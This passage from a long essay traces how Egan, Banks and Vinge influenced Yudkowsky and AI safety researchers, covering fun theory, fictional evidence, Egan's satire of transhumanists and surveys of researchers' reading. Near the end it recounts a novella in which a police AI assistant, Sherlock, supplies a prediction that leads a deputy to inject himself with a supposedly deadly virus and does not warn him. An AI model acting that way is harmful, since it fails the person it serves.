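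Some readers rightly objected that Yudkowsky had misread the novel. The passage he quotes shows that Peer takes up table legs after mathematics because his exoself assigns him passions at random, not because he has exhausted everything better. One reader, who had named himself after Peer, even thought that choosing at random was the best method available. He reasoned that since Peer believes he has infinite time and sees no value in repeating an experience exactly, he will eventually have every kind of fun there is if he keeps choosing this way.

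Other readers defended carpentry. One imagined something crawling out of the 89,402nd piece of wood and upsetting the carver's whole theory of table legs. Another said that a craftsman can pursue perfection forever. These are good reasons to carve table legs, but Peer carves them to add to his count.

The most difficult objection came from a reader who couldn't see why solving the nth irrelevant mathematical problem was any better than turning the nth table leg. If machines already met everyone's needs, neither would be useful. People might also learn to copy insights from one brain to another, and then working one out alone would be a kind of pretence. Someone else asked how such fun would differ from wireheading, or stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly, if neither affected the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that even the universe has nothing outside it to affect, so people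 had better be able to enjoy what is internal. Another answer was that wireheading offers no challenge, novelty or company.

These replies will satisfy people who already love novelty, but they give Peer no reason to change, since he is happy without it. By Yudkowsky's own account of boredom, a mind need not want novelty at all. He and Egan therefore disagree about which desires are worth keeping. The table legs are an effective test of this because most readers would rather not become Peer.

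### The extra lion

Yudkowsky also promised to explain what was wrong with Banks's Culture. *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) starts with the lesser faults. People in the Culture play brilliant games, but nothing in their lives depends on the games. If they want something, they ask a Mind. They never get smarter, and after about four hundred years they choose to die. He thinks they ought to be growing into Minds instead.

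Yudkowsky explains his main criticism of the Culture through C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, in which four children help Aslan, a great talking lion, defeat a witch. Aslan had mustered his army before the children arrived and could have led it without them. Yudkowsky thinks the plot would make more sense if they had to win on their own, and says the story has "an extra lion". In his view, the Minds play the same part in the Culture, and would take over the leading role in humanity's story even if they never meddled. He asks whether people wouldn't prefer to have the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds nearby, if they could.

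Banks wrote that the Culture's only justification for its comfortable life was the good it did for others. Yudkowsky finds this justification unstable because the Minds could do the good works better and faster by themselves, and because a society whose purpose is to relieve suffering will have no purpose once it succeeds.

His remedy is to delay creating Minds. The first superintelligence should have no experiences if possible, partly because nobody can undo the creation of a new kind of conscious being. People would then grow smarter at a comfortable pace and later decide for themselves what other minds to create. In 1998 he had been willing to see humanity die for the sake of something greater, but he later objected even to a kindly successor if it meant stepping on "six billion faces".

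Robin Hanson thought that Yudkowsky's intuitions differed from most people's, and saw little point in "just hearing his wish lists" without any engagement with moral philosophy. Yudkowsky asked what else he could offer. He said the only way to argue about what people want for its own sake is to share the images that bring out the preference. That may be true, but the choice of image matters a great deal. Aslan seems superfluous because Lewis made the children the heroes, whereas readers wouldn't object to an extra surgeon in a story about a sick child.

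Another reader didn't mind losing the leading role because, like most people, he had never expected to have it. A third recalled a scene from *Look to Windward* in which the composer Ziller asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as good as his. It says it could, but that this doesn't diminish his achievement, and the conversation compares composing with climbing a mountain when a helicopter could fly to the top. This is Banks's best answer to Yudkowsky, and it works for music and mountaineering, where people value doing the thing themselves. It doesn't help much with stopping a famine, where more people would die if humans insisted on doing the work without the machines.

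One reader hoped that Minds would have an economic reason to keep people around, because trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Another replied with an example in which a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets with the resources a human needs to make one of either. A Mind and a human together can produce 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets, while two Minds can produce 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. The human is therefore worth trading with only until the same resources are used for a second Mind. This supports Yudkowsky's premise that the Minds don't need people.

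The reader Zubon pointed out that, even with this remedy, at least one of six billion people will want to become a Mind immediately, and will then overshadow everyone else as the Minds would have. Yudkowsky suggested slowing down the subjective time of people who grow too fast, or separating them from the rest. But whatever does this must be stronger than anyone it restrains. His unconscious superintelligence can't upstage people, since it isn't a person, but it would still have as much power over them as the Minds do. That might satisfy readers who dislike the Culture because they would feel upstaged, but it would not satisfy those who see its citizens as pets.

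### Stories as evidence

The discussion then turned to whether beings in Banks's galaxy can easily make themselves smarter. Yudkowsky said they couldn't, because otherwise the Culture and the Idirans would have done it to win their war. He refused to accept *Excession* as part of the series because it implies otherwise. "It never happened," he said. He soon admitted that the point might not be relevant, since they were arguing about an invented world.

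In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Yudkowsky had warned against treating fiction as evidence. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003. Yudkowsky says that when he brought up advanced AI, more than half the time the first thing he heard about was the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. People did not take the films for prophecy, but they would ask whether AI hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as they might ask about a real war on another planet.

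A novelist wants a good story, and the most likely future may not make one. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anybody had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct and nothing replaces it. Even the most careful writers can't put "I don't know" into a plot. In Yudkowsky's parody, the hero boards an alien ship with a weapon that has a 30 per cent chance of being a titanium sword, a 20 per cent chance of being a crowbar and a 45 per cent chance of being a black discus from Stonehenge. A real author has to choose one, and each further choice makes the whole plot less likely to be right. If a plot depends on ten independent guesses, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11 per cent.

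People who start from a story also skip most of the work of narrowing down the possible futures. Suppose the future could go in any of 2¹⁰⁰ ways. Ninety-eight yes-or-no questions, each halving the possibilities, would leave four. Someone who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* skips those ninety-eight questions and argues only about the last two.

Yudkowsky once caught himself treating one of Vinge's characters as a real person. Somebody had said that Vinge didn't seem to expect much from linking brains to computers, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced of the travellers in *Marooned in Realtime*, isn't all that powerful. Yudkowsky answered indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware. Then he realized that Tunç, being fictional, had never had any. He could fairly say only that Vinge chose to write the character that way, for reasons that might or might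 not include his honest forecast of the technology.

Some readers defended the use of stories. One compared them to a compressed file, because mentioning *The Matrix* takes a second while explaining a simulated world takes an hour, although the short version brings in a lot of noise. Another had worked out from Asimov's First Law that robots forbidden to let people come to harm would have to lock everyone in padded cells, so arguments about dangerous AI didn't sound crazy to him when he later heard them. Fiction led him to a sound conclusion, but he reached it by reasoning about the law, and that reasoning doesn't depend on Asimov's plots.

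A third asked whether he could use *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* to show how a machine's moral rules might break down in conditions its designer hadn't foreseen. Yudkowsky replied that a vivid example makes a problem easier to understand but also makes it seem more probable. He didn't want people to stop reading science fiction. He said that people who have never read any tend to picture the future as the present with silver jumpsuits and jetpacks.

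His warning mostly doesn't apply to his own essays on Peer and the Minds. He asks whether anyone would want to carve table legs as an upload. He doesn't predict that uploads will, and a story can help answer his question without being a forecast. But the novelist's needs can still distort the answer. Banks gave the Minds names, jokes and many of the best lines because a novel needs characters, whereas a superintelligence that ran basic services and never spoke might not overshadow anyone.

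Yudkowsky later wrote a great deal of fiction himself, including the very long *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and one reader of the 2007 essay called the irony delicious. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he told Horgan that nonfiction conveys knowledge and fiction conveys experience. He said he can explain a theorem with diagrams but needs a character to show what it feels like to use it. He has also written a story that crosses Vinge's fiction with Egan's, which he meant as a bit of deranged fun, and he apologized when it turned into philosophy.

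## Egan's dispute with the readers he inspired

Yudkowsky wrote his fun theory as an admirer of Greg Egan, but Egan thought very little of Yudkowsky's movement, transhumanism. Many of Egan's keenest readers were *transhumanists*, who want to use technology to extend human abilities far beyond their present limits. In 2008 the philosopher Russell Blackford asked on his blog whether the name carried too much baggage, and Egan replied that it did. *On the baggage of transhumanism* (Blackford 2009) quotes him as calling the label "a useful filter to identify crackpots", though he allowed that this might be unfair on a tiny proportion of people. Blackford thought his own worldview was very close to Egan's. He defended only the idea that improving human bodies and minds is desirable within limits, and he was sceptical about the singularity himself.

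### Science and "SF-grade" ideas

Blackford also interviewed Egan that year, and the magazine *Aurealis* published the interview in August 2009. In the full interview, Egan said he didn't mind that people he disagreed with enjoyed his books. His complaint was that many transhumanists had lost track of the difference between science and an "SF-grade" idea, which breaks no obvious law of physics or logic and so is good enough for a story. If they liked such an idea, they assumed it was practical and perhaps imminent. Egan had told Farr in 1997 that popular science had sometimes led him astray too, and that he was now reading postgraduate physics textbooks instead.

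One transhumanist emailed Egan to say it was criminal that not every intelligent person in the world was working on uploading. The transhumanist argued that immortal software would have no serious problems, so anyone who failed to hurry it along had blood on their hands. Egan also favoured immortality, but he thought that if cheap uploading arrived within ten years, the upheaval could make a century of ordinary bloodshed "look like a walk in the park". That is a fair objection to rushing, although people who expect to die before a slower approach succeeds might still prefer the upheaval.

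Egan was harsher about *seed AI*, a program that keeps rewriting itself until it is effectively all-powerful. He had enjoyed the idea in Vinge's fiction, but he was amazed that people wanted to hand the planet to a benign superintelligence, mainly so that a hostile one wouldn't enslave them first. He said anyone who thought such machines overwhelmingly likely was "waving their hands at close to the speed of light". The argument is less silly than he makes it sound, because if somebody is going to build a superintelligence anyway, it matters a great deal that the first one is good. But Egan doubted that anybody would build one, and that premise needed the most support.

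Egan did expect machine minds eventually. In 1998 he told O'Keeffe he was fairly sure that some software, perhaps a simulated lizard, would be conscious in his lifetime. He thought scanning a person might take fifty years longer than building a computer able to run one. The same year he told Pavón that computers would be as conscious as people once they had the same flexibility and education, which might take a century or more. In 2009 he told David Conyers that it might be absurd to expect people to travel between the stars as data in a hundred years, but that it seemed equally absurd that humanity could flourish for ten thousand years and never find anything as robust as uploading. He also told Conyers he hated the word "transhuman" because it suggests beings who have become incomprehensible to us.

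### A very large notebook

Egan doubts that any mind would be incomprehensible to us in that way. Blackford (2009) asked him about Freud's remark that science keeps humbling humanity, first by moving the Earth from the centre of the universe and then by making people a kind of animal, and posted part of the answer as a teaser in *Interview with Greg Egan*. Egan thought the humbling had a limit, because humans have already crossed a threshold that puts them on an equal footing with any other being capable of abstract reasoning.

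His model for this threshold is *Turing completeness*. A computer is Turing-complete if it can perform a small set of basic operations that programmers can combine into any computation. So, given enough time and memory, every such computer can run any program that any other can.

Egan suspected that a human with enough patience and "a very large notebook" could understand whatever aliens with a billion-year head start had to say, even though the aliens might think faster and know more. He compared minds to his own computers. His Amiga from 1988 could do anything his iMac from 2008 could, except respond to outside events in real time, if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day.

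He offered this as a suspicion, and his novels are consistent with it. Zack Davis, in *Comment on “Death and the Gorgon”*, points to an aside in Egan's *Schild's Ladder* (2002) that the human kind of general intelligence can be improved only by adding speed and memory. That view would also explain why, as Yudkowsky noticed, the citizens of *Diaspora* are no smarter than people.

Readers on LessWrong objected that a person can carry out the steps of a computation without understanding it. Suppose an alien's brain performs 10¹⁶ simple operations a second, and a woman with a notebook works through them at one per second. She needs more than 300 million years to reproduce one second of the alien's thought. By the end, the notebook may contain a brilliant idea about physics, but she has only copied and added digits and may have no notion of what the idea is. One reader compared Egan's patient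 human to the man in the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", who follows a rule book to write good replies in Chinese without knowing the language. Another thought that even a chimpanzee could simulate a human brain this way, given unlimited time, paper and training.

This objection is to Egan's inference from what a person could compute to what a person could grasp, not to Turing completeness. His only argument for that inference was the analogy.

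Commenters on Blackford's blog had raised related doubts. One said that by the same argument earthworms should be able to understand people, since they have neurons too. But Egan's argument covers only minds that have mastered abstract reasoning, which no earthworm has. Another commenter gave a better example, the chess programs Chessmaster and Rybka. They ran on the same hardware, but Rybka was about 400 rating points stronger, enough to score about ten of every eleven points against Chessmaster. Minds with the same basic tools may likewise differ enormously in what they do with them.

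The best defence of Egan came from a LessWrong reader who pointed out how much people already do with paper. Someone who can reliably get from one equation to the next can follow a proof of any length, because they don't have to remember the earlier steps or attend to them all at once. But a person can check that each line follows from the last without seeing why the theorem is true. One of Blackford's commenters thought that understanding requires holding many relationships in mind at once, and a notebook helps much less with that. The defender also accepted that some people might be above the threshold and others below it, in which case Egan's "we" doesn't include everyone.

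Another reader asked why the highest kind of intelligence should happen to be the kind that lets a primate start farming. It would be less of a coincidence if our ancestors had become just smart enough to farm, with much greater intelligence still possible. Egan could answer that reaching the highest kind made farming possible, so it is no coincidence that the two came together.

In a different reply, a reader accepted all of Egan's claims about understanding but argued that, even if AIs had no thought that a patient human couldn't follow, they could still run millions of times faster, copy their best experts and cooperate better than any human organization. The reader added that the Industrial Revolution transformed economic growth without any change in people's brains. Egan's own fiction supports this argument. As Davis notes, the citizens in *Diaspora* run 800 times faster than the fleshers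 (about fifteen years to a flesher's week) and could have destroyed them in a war.

Speed matters because Egan made an exception, in passing, for responding to events in real time. In a war, nobody has unlimited time to work through a problem in a notebook. According to one LessWrong reader, Egan had assumed in the 2008 discussion that people could keep up by using non-conscious software tools. That might work for a while, but a person who has to read the results before acting on them would still be the slowest part of the system. Superintelligence could therefore be dangerous even if Egan's claim is entirely true.

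### Zendegi

Egan expressed his low opinion of the movement in *Zendegi* (2010), a novel about brain mapping and virtual reality set mostly in Iran. *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book* quotes a review that describes the satire. A stranger named Nate Caplan introduces himself to Nasim, one of the main characters, by announcing that he has an IQ of 160, perfect health and half a million dollars to give her. He wants to be the first person she uploads, once she has fixed the bugs. He tells her she can always reach him through his blog, Overpowering Falsehood, "the number one site for rational thinking about the future". The name parodies Overcoming Bias, the blog that Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky had set up. The reviewer thought Egan wanted readers to compare Caplan, who is trying to save himself, with Martin, who is trying to bring up his son.

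The novel also has a Benign Superintelligence Bootstrap Project, which resembles the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the organization Yudkowsky had helped found in 2000. The Project plans to build a seed AI and expects something god-like to emerge within weeks or even hours. The forum post *Greg Egan’s 2010 novel, Zendegi, has a few scenes satirizing rationalists* quotes a man named Churchland explaining that the Project has invited him to fund it. It also quotes a pitch for software that would abridge novels so that busy people could feel "just as Prousty in two hours as they would have in eight". The Project persuades a billionaire who hopes for immortality to give it his fortune. He dies disappointed, and his five billion dollars have paid for "padded salaries and empty verbiage".

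This proves little as an argument, because a dishonest organization can raise money for a sound idea. It may work better as a warning to donors, who can't easily tell whether a project that promises a god is making any progress.

The reviewer found the satire feeble, and thought Egan was too kind for mockery and not a good enough mimic. On LessWrong, one reader enjoyed the irony that *Permutation City* and *Diaspora* had probably helped to inspire the institute's founders, which made Egan partly responsible for what he was satirizing. Another was puzzled that the book treats people who worry about AI as crazy while warning that software modelled on the brain could go horribly wrong, a fear that many of the people it mocks shared. This reader also thought Caplan, a ruthless millionaire who never has trouble acting on his plans, was a poor likeness, because the people the reader had in mind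 struggled to write a few useful pages a day. The reader suspected that Egan would agree with them about most things if he came to one of their meetings.

Some of these readers clearly enjoyed his jokes. One of LessWrong's most popular comments was a line from his story "Crystal Nights" (2008), in which a character describes the modern version of Pascal's wager. Pascal had argued that belief in God is a good bet because the stakes are so high. In the modern version, the bettor sucks up to as many transhumanists as possible in case one of them turns into God.

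Hanson, who had once wanted to know what people like him had done wrong in *The Cassini Division*, discussed *Zendegi* on Overcoming Bias itself. In the comments, readers argued about whether wealth should decide who gets to transcend human limits. One thought it obviously shouldn't, and another replied with a case in which two uploads have equal fortunes, but one makes two descendants and the other makes 4,000. Sharing all the money equally would cost the smaller family 99.9 per cent of its inheritance, only because the other upload had made more people. The first reader answered that the issue was who could afford the technology to begin with, not what copies deserve afterwards. That question is more relevant to the novel, in which Caplan tries to buy his way to the front of the queue.

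### The comment on John Baez's blog

In 2011 the mathematical physicist John Baez published an interview with Yudkowsky on his blog. A scornful comment appeared beneath it under Egan's name, and LessWrong readers presumed that he had written it. The commenter accused Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom of inventing probabilities for "immensely unlikely scenarios" and adjusting the figures until their own projects came out ahead of every other good cause. The commenter also suggested that some people found this irresistible because thinking they were saving the universe appealed to their vanity.

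The complaint is about *expected value*, the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. A project with a one in 10¹² chance of saving 10¹⁵ future lives saves a thousand on average, more than a medical charity that is certain to save a hundred. If the chance is one in 10¹⁴, the average falls to ten, and the charity is the better choice. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart by intuition. Baez agreed that this was "a highly unstable way to make decisions".

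The objection is strong against people who work on the danger despite thinking it extremely unlikely, but it has no force against those who think it likely. One LessWrong reader replied that a small yearly chance can add up to near certainty over time. At one per cent a year, the chance of at least one disaster in a century is about 63 per cent. At one in a million a year, it is about 0.01 per cent. The reply therefore depends on the yearly chance, which the two sides disagreed about.

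In a later comment, Egan objected to the idea that everybody else must either follow Yudkowsky or spend their lives proving him wrong. He would rather contribute to Baez's Azimuth Project or get involved in refugee support again. He conceded that the arguments against Yudkowsky were appeals to intuition as well. But if neither side has a decisive argument, it is hard to see how Egan could be so sure that the scenarios were immensely unlikely, since a very low probability needs as much support as a high one.

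A LessWrong reader also asked Egan what he would do with $100,000 if he had to give it to charity. Egan said he would spend a week or two looking for a research project in tropical medicine that could make good use of the money, and if he didn't find one, he would give it to Médecins Sans Frontières. He didn't believe in an "existential threat" from AI.

### Frozen heads and Optimized Giving

Egan's novella *Death and the Gorgon* (2024) took on the same people again, after their movement had grown much richer. A vault in a disused Colorado coal mine collapses, killing a guard and thawing 107 human heads. The heads belong to clients of Vitrosophy, a *cryonics* company, which freezes the dead in the hope that future technology can revive them. Beth, the local sheriff, phones the relatives and learns that many of the dead had won their places in a lottery that a charity called Optimized Giving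 ran for the terminally ill. One father tells her that his son killed himself long before his cancer would have killed him, because the charity gave him only three months to use his place. According to Davis, Beth and a colleague at the FBI come to suspect that winners earn their places by carrying out contract killings, and that a rival gang destroyed the vault in revenge.

Beth's husband Gary would be glad to wake up in a robot body, or with no body at all, if he still had his memories and personality. But he thinks freezing does too much damage, and that software can't "autocorrect a few keystrokes into a million-word autobiography". The software would have to start from a generic person with his background and add a few hints from what was left of his brain. Millions of people a bit like him will be born anyway, and he sees no reason to pay for one of them to have his name. Gary doesn't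 object to the uploads of *Permutation City*, as long as the copy is good. His argument is more useful than the murder plot because it would apply even to an honest company.

Takács, in *#BogiReads*, calls the story a satire on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Davis singles out the movement's *longtermists*, who give great weight to the far future, and admits to belonging to the wider subculture that Egan is mocking.

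Davis thinks much of the portrait is recognizable. A professor tells Beth that Optimized Giving equates any delay in spreading through space with murdering everyone who will never exist as a result. Davis calls this a somewhat uncharitable summary of a real argument by Bostrom. Effective altruist organizations don't arrange murders, but they did take money from Sam Bankman-Fried, who set up his fraudulent cryptocurrency business to raise funds for the movement. Davis accepts that the recipients didn't know about the fraud, but points out that most members of Optimized Giving wouldn't know about the killings either.

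Davis mainly criticizes Egan for dismissing the movement's ideas without answering them. The narrator calls conquering AIs, a simulated universe and hostile aliens stale clichés from old science fiction, and remarks that a bright teenager could have had fun puncturing them, but the story doesn't do so. Yudkowsky had warned people not to believe something because they had met it in a story, but as Davis says, an idea isn't false because science fiction writers have used it, either.

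Davis credits Egan with one real argument. Beth compares people who think they control the happiness of the next trillion years to a child who hopes to break the laws of relativity by twirling a rope millions of miles long. Turning a million-mile rope once a second would require the far end to move at more than thirty times the speed of light, which is impossible, so the child has no such control over it. Davis agrees that the claim that a charity has power over the distant future is surprising and needs good evidence. The comparison is much weaker when applied to a danger that might arrive within a few decades, because the distance in time is short.

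The story closes with Beth's remark about making computers "competent enough to help bring down the fools" who believe that computers will be omnipotent. Davis finds this odd coming from an author whose software characters carry out engineering on an astronomical scale. Davis also mentions that leading AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their signatures show that people outside the movement take the risk seriously, though they don't prove that it is real.

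### What Sherlock would do

The computer in that last line is Sherlock, a police assistant much like ChatGPT. Beth's deputy, Ken, treats it as a friend. Sherlock makes feeble puns, writes a rap song about their partnership, and blames the cave-in on a rival company with almost no evidence. At the climax, Ken goes undercover as a dying believer known online as DarkCardinal, with Sherlock telling him what to say. His contact in the charity orders him to prove his loyalty by injecting a supposedly deadly virus. Sherlock predicts that DarkCardinal would think it over for a while and then do it, so Ken puts the needle in his arm.

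Davis considered this a realistic mistake for a language model of roughly GPT-4's ability, which could imitate a character without keeping track of what would happen if someone acted on its words. Other LessWrong readers blamed the question, since Ken had asked what DarkCardinal would do and Sherlock's answer was probably correct. If Ken had explained the situation and asked what he should do, a good model would have told him to refuse. Both sides have a point, but a human partner would have seen that Ken was about to get himself killed by acting on a prediction about DarkCardinal, and would have warned him without being asked.

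Egan had doubted such systems long before he wrote the story. In about 2016, after Google had repeatedly put other men's photographs beside his biography, he wrote on his website that it was laughable to think Google's AI would ever make sense of information on the web. After reading the novella in 2024, Davis had the impression that Egan still didn't think human-level AI was at all close. Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" that Anthropic's AI, Claude, guided by a mathematician, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified the computer-checked proof as correct. Egan's claim about the notebook is a separate matter, because human readers may be able to understand a proof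 whoever finds it.

When someone on Twitter found it funny that the LessWrong crowd liked his books, Egan replied that some of them still liked the "early, funny ones", written before there was a cult to mock. Davis does treasure the early novels most, but because of not being smart enough to appreciate the invented physics in the later ones. Egan's own theory implies that Davis should be able to understand that physics with patience and a large enough notebook.

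## What other AI researchers and laboratory founders took from the novels

Yudkowsky has described his reading in detail, but other people in AI have said much less about theirs. A novel could have drawn them into the field, given them words and images for ideas they already had, or changed what they believed about intelligent machines. Borrowed words are the easiest to find because they appear in print. Changes of belief are much harder to trace because hardly anyone writes down their opinions before reading a novel.

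### Twenty researchers and their reading

Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard (2022), in *What AI researchers read*, interviewed twenty practising AI researchers in the United Kingdom about what they read for pleasure. They called the study a pilot and combined the interviews with existing evidence. They concluded that literature affects what researchers study, why they choose the career, how they form communities, how they explain their work, how they think about ethics, and how they imagine the societies their work might lead to. Willard McCarty (2022), who had been looking for thorough studies of AI and science fiction, repeated in *AI & SF?* their remark that empirical ones had been lacking.

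One interviewee in Dillon's (2022) *Tell me what you read (or watch)* wanted to become an expert in cognitive robotics largely because of Asimov's robot stories, whose heroine, Susan Calvin, is a robot psychologist. Another was working on network technology when William Gibson's *Neuromancer* came out. The novel made the team think about a cooler interface, though it didn't give them their research ideas. A third, who worked on machines that respond to emotion, had learned about human behaviour from Agatha Christie.

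When the interviewees talked about the futures their research might bring, they drew mostly on science fiction, including Banks's Culture and Kim Stanley Robinson's novels about settling Mars. The Bloomsbury group of writers and artists in early twentieth-century London also came up, as a model for a world without work.

One of the major AI research centres in the UK has two communal areas named after Asimov and Banks. A researcher told the interviewers that she took the names as a signal that it was important to read their work, so she came to the books through her job. Dillon thinks shared reading helps a community hold together but may also shut out people who haven't read the same things, especially if most of the favourites are by white British and American men, as the interviews suggested.

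Dillon also warns that people very rarely build what a story describes, and that famous cases of such direct influence often turn out to be untrue. Arthur C. Clarke proposed the global communications satellite in a 1945 letter to a magazine, not in a story. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, did take an idea from Clarke's fiction. He and scientists at a national laboratory spent six months trying to design a pulley that could haul things into space, but they failed.

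The study is too small to show how common any of this is. If one of the twenty interviewees credited a robot story with their choice of career, the true share among all researchers could plausibly be anything from about 0.1 to 25 per cent, even if the twenty were a random sample. The interviewees were also reporting on themselves, to people who had come to ask about books. And they worked on AI in general, so the study provides little evidence about why anyone came to worry about AI's dangers.

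### Routes into AI safety

No published survey appears to have asked AI safety researchers directly whether novels brought them into the field. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers the personalities of about 125 researchers and their views of the field. A comment under *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* mentions another survey, about arguments, in which seventy people said what had converted them.

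The funder Open Philanthropy came closest to measuring the novels' influence in 2020, when it surveyed 217 people, most of them involved or interested in work to protect the long-term future, which includes AI safety. It asked what had mattered to them between the ages of eleven and nineteen, and gave "a particular book/blog/article" as one example. It did not publish how many named a novel. In the part of the results about how people first encountered these ideas, it names only one work of fiction, Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

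People and organizations seem to have mattered more than any kind of writing. When Eli Rose, who ran the survey, divided up the credit respondents gave to their few largest influences, organizations received roughly 40 per cent, direct contact with particular people 30 per cent, and books, blog posts and other writing 15 per cent. The writers who ranked highest were Nick Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the moral philosopher Peter Singer, all known mainly for their arguments.

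Rose acknowledges that the survey was by invitation, covered people who had stayed in the field, and favoured those who had arrived fairly recently. Most of the influences it recorded date from 2015 to 2018, so it would have missed many people who read Vinge or Egan in the 1990s.

*How to become an AI safety researcher* describes the careers of eleven people in more detail. Three of them said Bostrom's *Superintelligence* strongly influenced their decision to work on AI safety, and three said the same of writing by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization. None of the routes below begins with a 1990s novel.

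| Researcher | What led to AI safety |
| --- | --- |
| Alex Turner | Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story in 2016, then *Superintelligence* in 2017, which convinced him the problem was serious |
| Scott Emmons | Singer's *Practical Ethics*, then *Superintelligence* and 80,000 Hours |
| Ondrej Bajgar | A long article on the blog Wait But Why, then AI conferences where few people seemed to think about long-term effects |
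| Justin Shovelain | Posts by Yudkowsky and others on a mailing list, from about 2003 |
| John Wentworth | An interest in what it means for something to be an agent, which grew while he worked as a data scientist |
| Ethan Perez | 80,000 Hours, then a research paper on making AI safe through debate |

The eleven were not a random sample, and people asked about their careers may not think to mention what they read as teenagers. But these accounts show that someone can enter the field without Vinge, Egan or Banks.

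The novels may still have influenced some of these people indirectly. Shovelain and Turner both read Yudkowsky, who had read Vinge and Egan. If a novel changed what Yudkowsky wrote, it could have affected readers who had never heard of it, and those readers would name Yudkowsky in a survey. How much of this influence came from the novelists is unknown. Yudkowsky gives most of the credit for his choice of career to Vinge's forecast, which he might have encountered without the fiction.

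### Readers who were already interested

Many people in AI have read these novels, but that doesn't show that the novels led them into the field, because people who are already fascinated by thinking machines are more likely to read books about them.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 students are fascinated by such machines. Of those, 80 read Vinge, and so do 100 of the other 900. Suppose also that the books have no effect on anybody's career. One in five of the fascinated students and one in a hundred of the others go into AI, whether or not they have read him.

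| Students | Number | Go into AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fascinated, read Vinge | 80 | 16 |
| Fascinated, did not read him | 20 | 4 |
| Not fascinated, read Vinge | 100 | 1 |
| Not fascinated, did not read him | 800 | 8 |

Of the 180 readers, 17 go into AI (about 9 per cent), compared with 12 of the 820 students who didn't read him (about 1.5 per cent). Readers are six times as likely to enter the field, even though reading him had no effect. Somebody could discover this only by measuring the students' interest before they read the books, and nobody has done so for real AI researchers.

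Some readers looked for the fiction because of interests they already had. In January 1995, Angus Patterson wrote to Cypherpunks, a mailing list for people who wanted to protect privacy with cryptography, because he had been trying to get Vinge's *True Names*, which was out of print. He asked whether anyone had scanned it and whether Vinge had written anything else about cryptography or anonymity. His message survives in Del Torto's reply, *Vernor Vinge's "A Fire Upon the Deep"* (1995). The shortage of copies could have made a decent experiment if someone had compared, over time, the subscribers who wanted *True Names* and found a copy with those who wanted it and didn't.

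Asking people isn't enough to establish what influenced them, because their answers depend on the question. When Open Philanthropy asked survey respondents to name their influences unprompted, it ranked 13th or 15th among the organizations, writings and groups they credited, depending on the measure. When it showed them a list that included itself, it ranked first or second. About a fifth of the fifty respondents examined closely contradicted themselves, naming one thing as a top influence on their lives and later ranking something else from the list above it. An AI researcher asked whether science fiction influenced them may likewise answer an easier question, such as whether they like science fiction.

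Credit is also hard to divide between a book and whoever recommended it. Open Philanthropy's survey report discusses a case in which a friend casually suggests the Harry Potter story, and the reader loves it and ends up spending a lot of time on LessWrong. Open Philanthropy would credit the story, because anyone could have recommended it but no other story would have had the same effect. That rule is reasonable, though a reader without such a friend might never have opened the story.

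Two science fiction readers on a forum for effective altruists both accepted longtermism but disagreed about whether the genre had helped them reach that view. *Reading science fiction to build intuition about longtermism* drew on courses its writer had helped to lead, in which many students found it hard to think about effects more than a century away. The writer had never had this difficulty and suspected that reading a great deal of science fiction was part of the reason. The other reader, who had also read a lot of it, replied that most fictional examples of people shaping the future were unconvincing. Asimov's psychohistory, a science that predicts the behaviour of whole civilizations, was in this reader's view fine for a story and "very silly as an actual concept".

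### What readers of Vinge say

Vinge died in March 2024, and LessWrong readers paid tribute to him under a post titled *Vernor Vinge, who coined the term technological singularity*. One wrote that reading *A Fire Upon the Deep* "was literally life-changing for me". That reader is probably Wei Dai. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy?* describes Dai as a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and digital currencies and for long-standing contributions to AI safety.

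After Yudkowsky's, this is the strongest first-hand claim for any of the novels, but the writer doesn't say what changed. They go on to thank Vinge for drawing attention to the singularity so skilfully and so early, and for urging people to think about how society should approach it. Vinge did most of that urging in his essay and talks. The novel may have led this reader to pay attention to them, in which case the argument came from the nonfiction. The comment ends in disappointment, because the writer thinks the world has largely wasted the chance to prepare.

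Another reader recalled "godshatter", the word Vinge coined in the same book for the fragments of a dying Power packed into Pham's head. It had become so familiar on LessWrong that an essay could use it without defining it. This is good evidence of a shared vocabulary but not of anyone's beliefs, since people can take a word from a novel and reject everything else in it, as Egan's readers do when they mention Peer's table legs.

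The clearest change of belief in the discussion came from a talk Vinge gave to a small audience at San Diego State University in about 2009. He said it would be important to distinguish good superhuman beings from bad ones, and suggested that bad ones nearly always try to pull people deeper into their influence, while good ones send people away better off and free to do as they like. One listener said they got from this their view that, other things being equal, it is bad to make others increasingly dependent on oneself. The Culture's Minds look doubtful by that standard, because hardly anyone in the Culture goes far without a terminal. A second reader had come to doubt the principle, because children draw their parents in and lovers want to be needed, and neither is evil.

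The evidence of influence on other researchers is weaker. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, keeps a list of books that includes *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*. A blogger at Educating Silicon found the novel through the list and, in a 2025 list of AI stories, described its computer as "a kind of benevolent paperclip maximizer". Karpathy's list doesn't show why he included the novel or what he took from it.

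### Laboratory founders and the Culture

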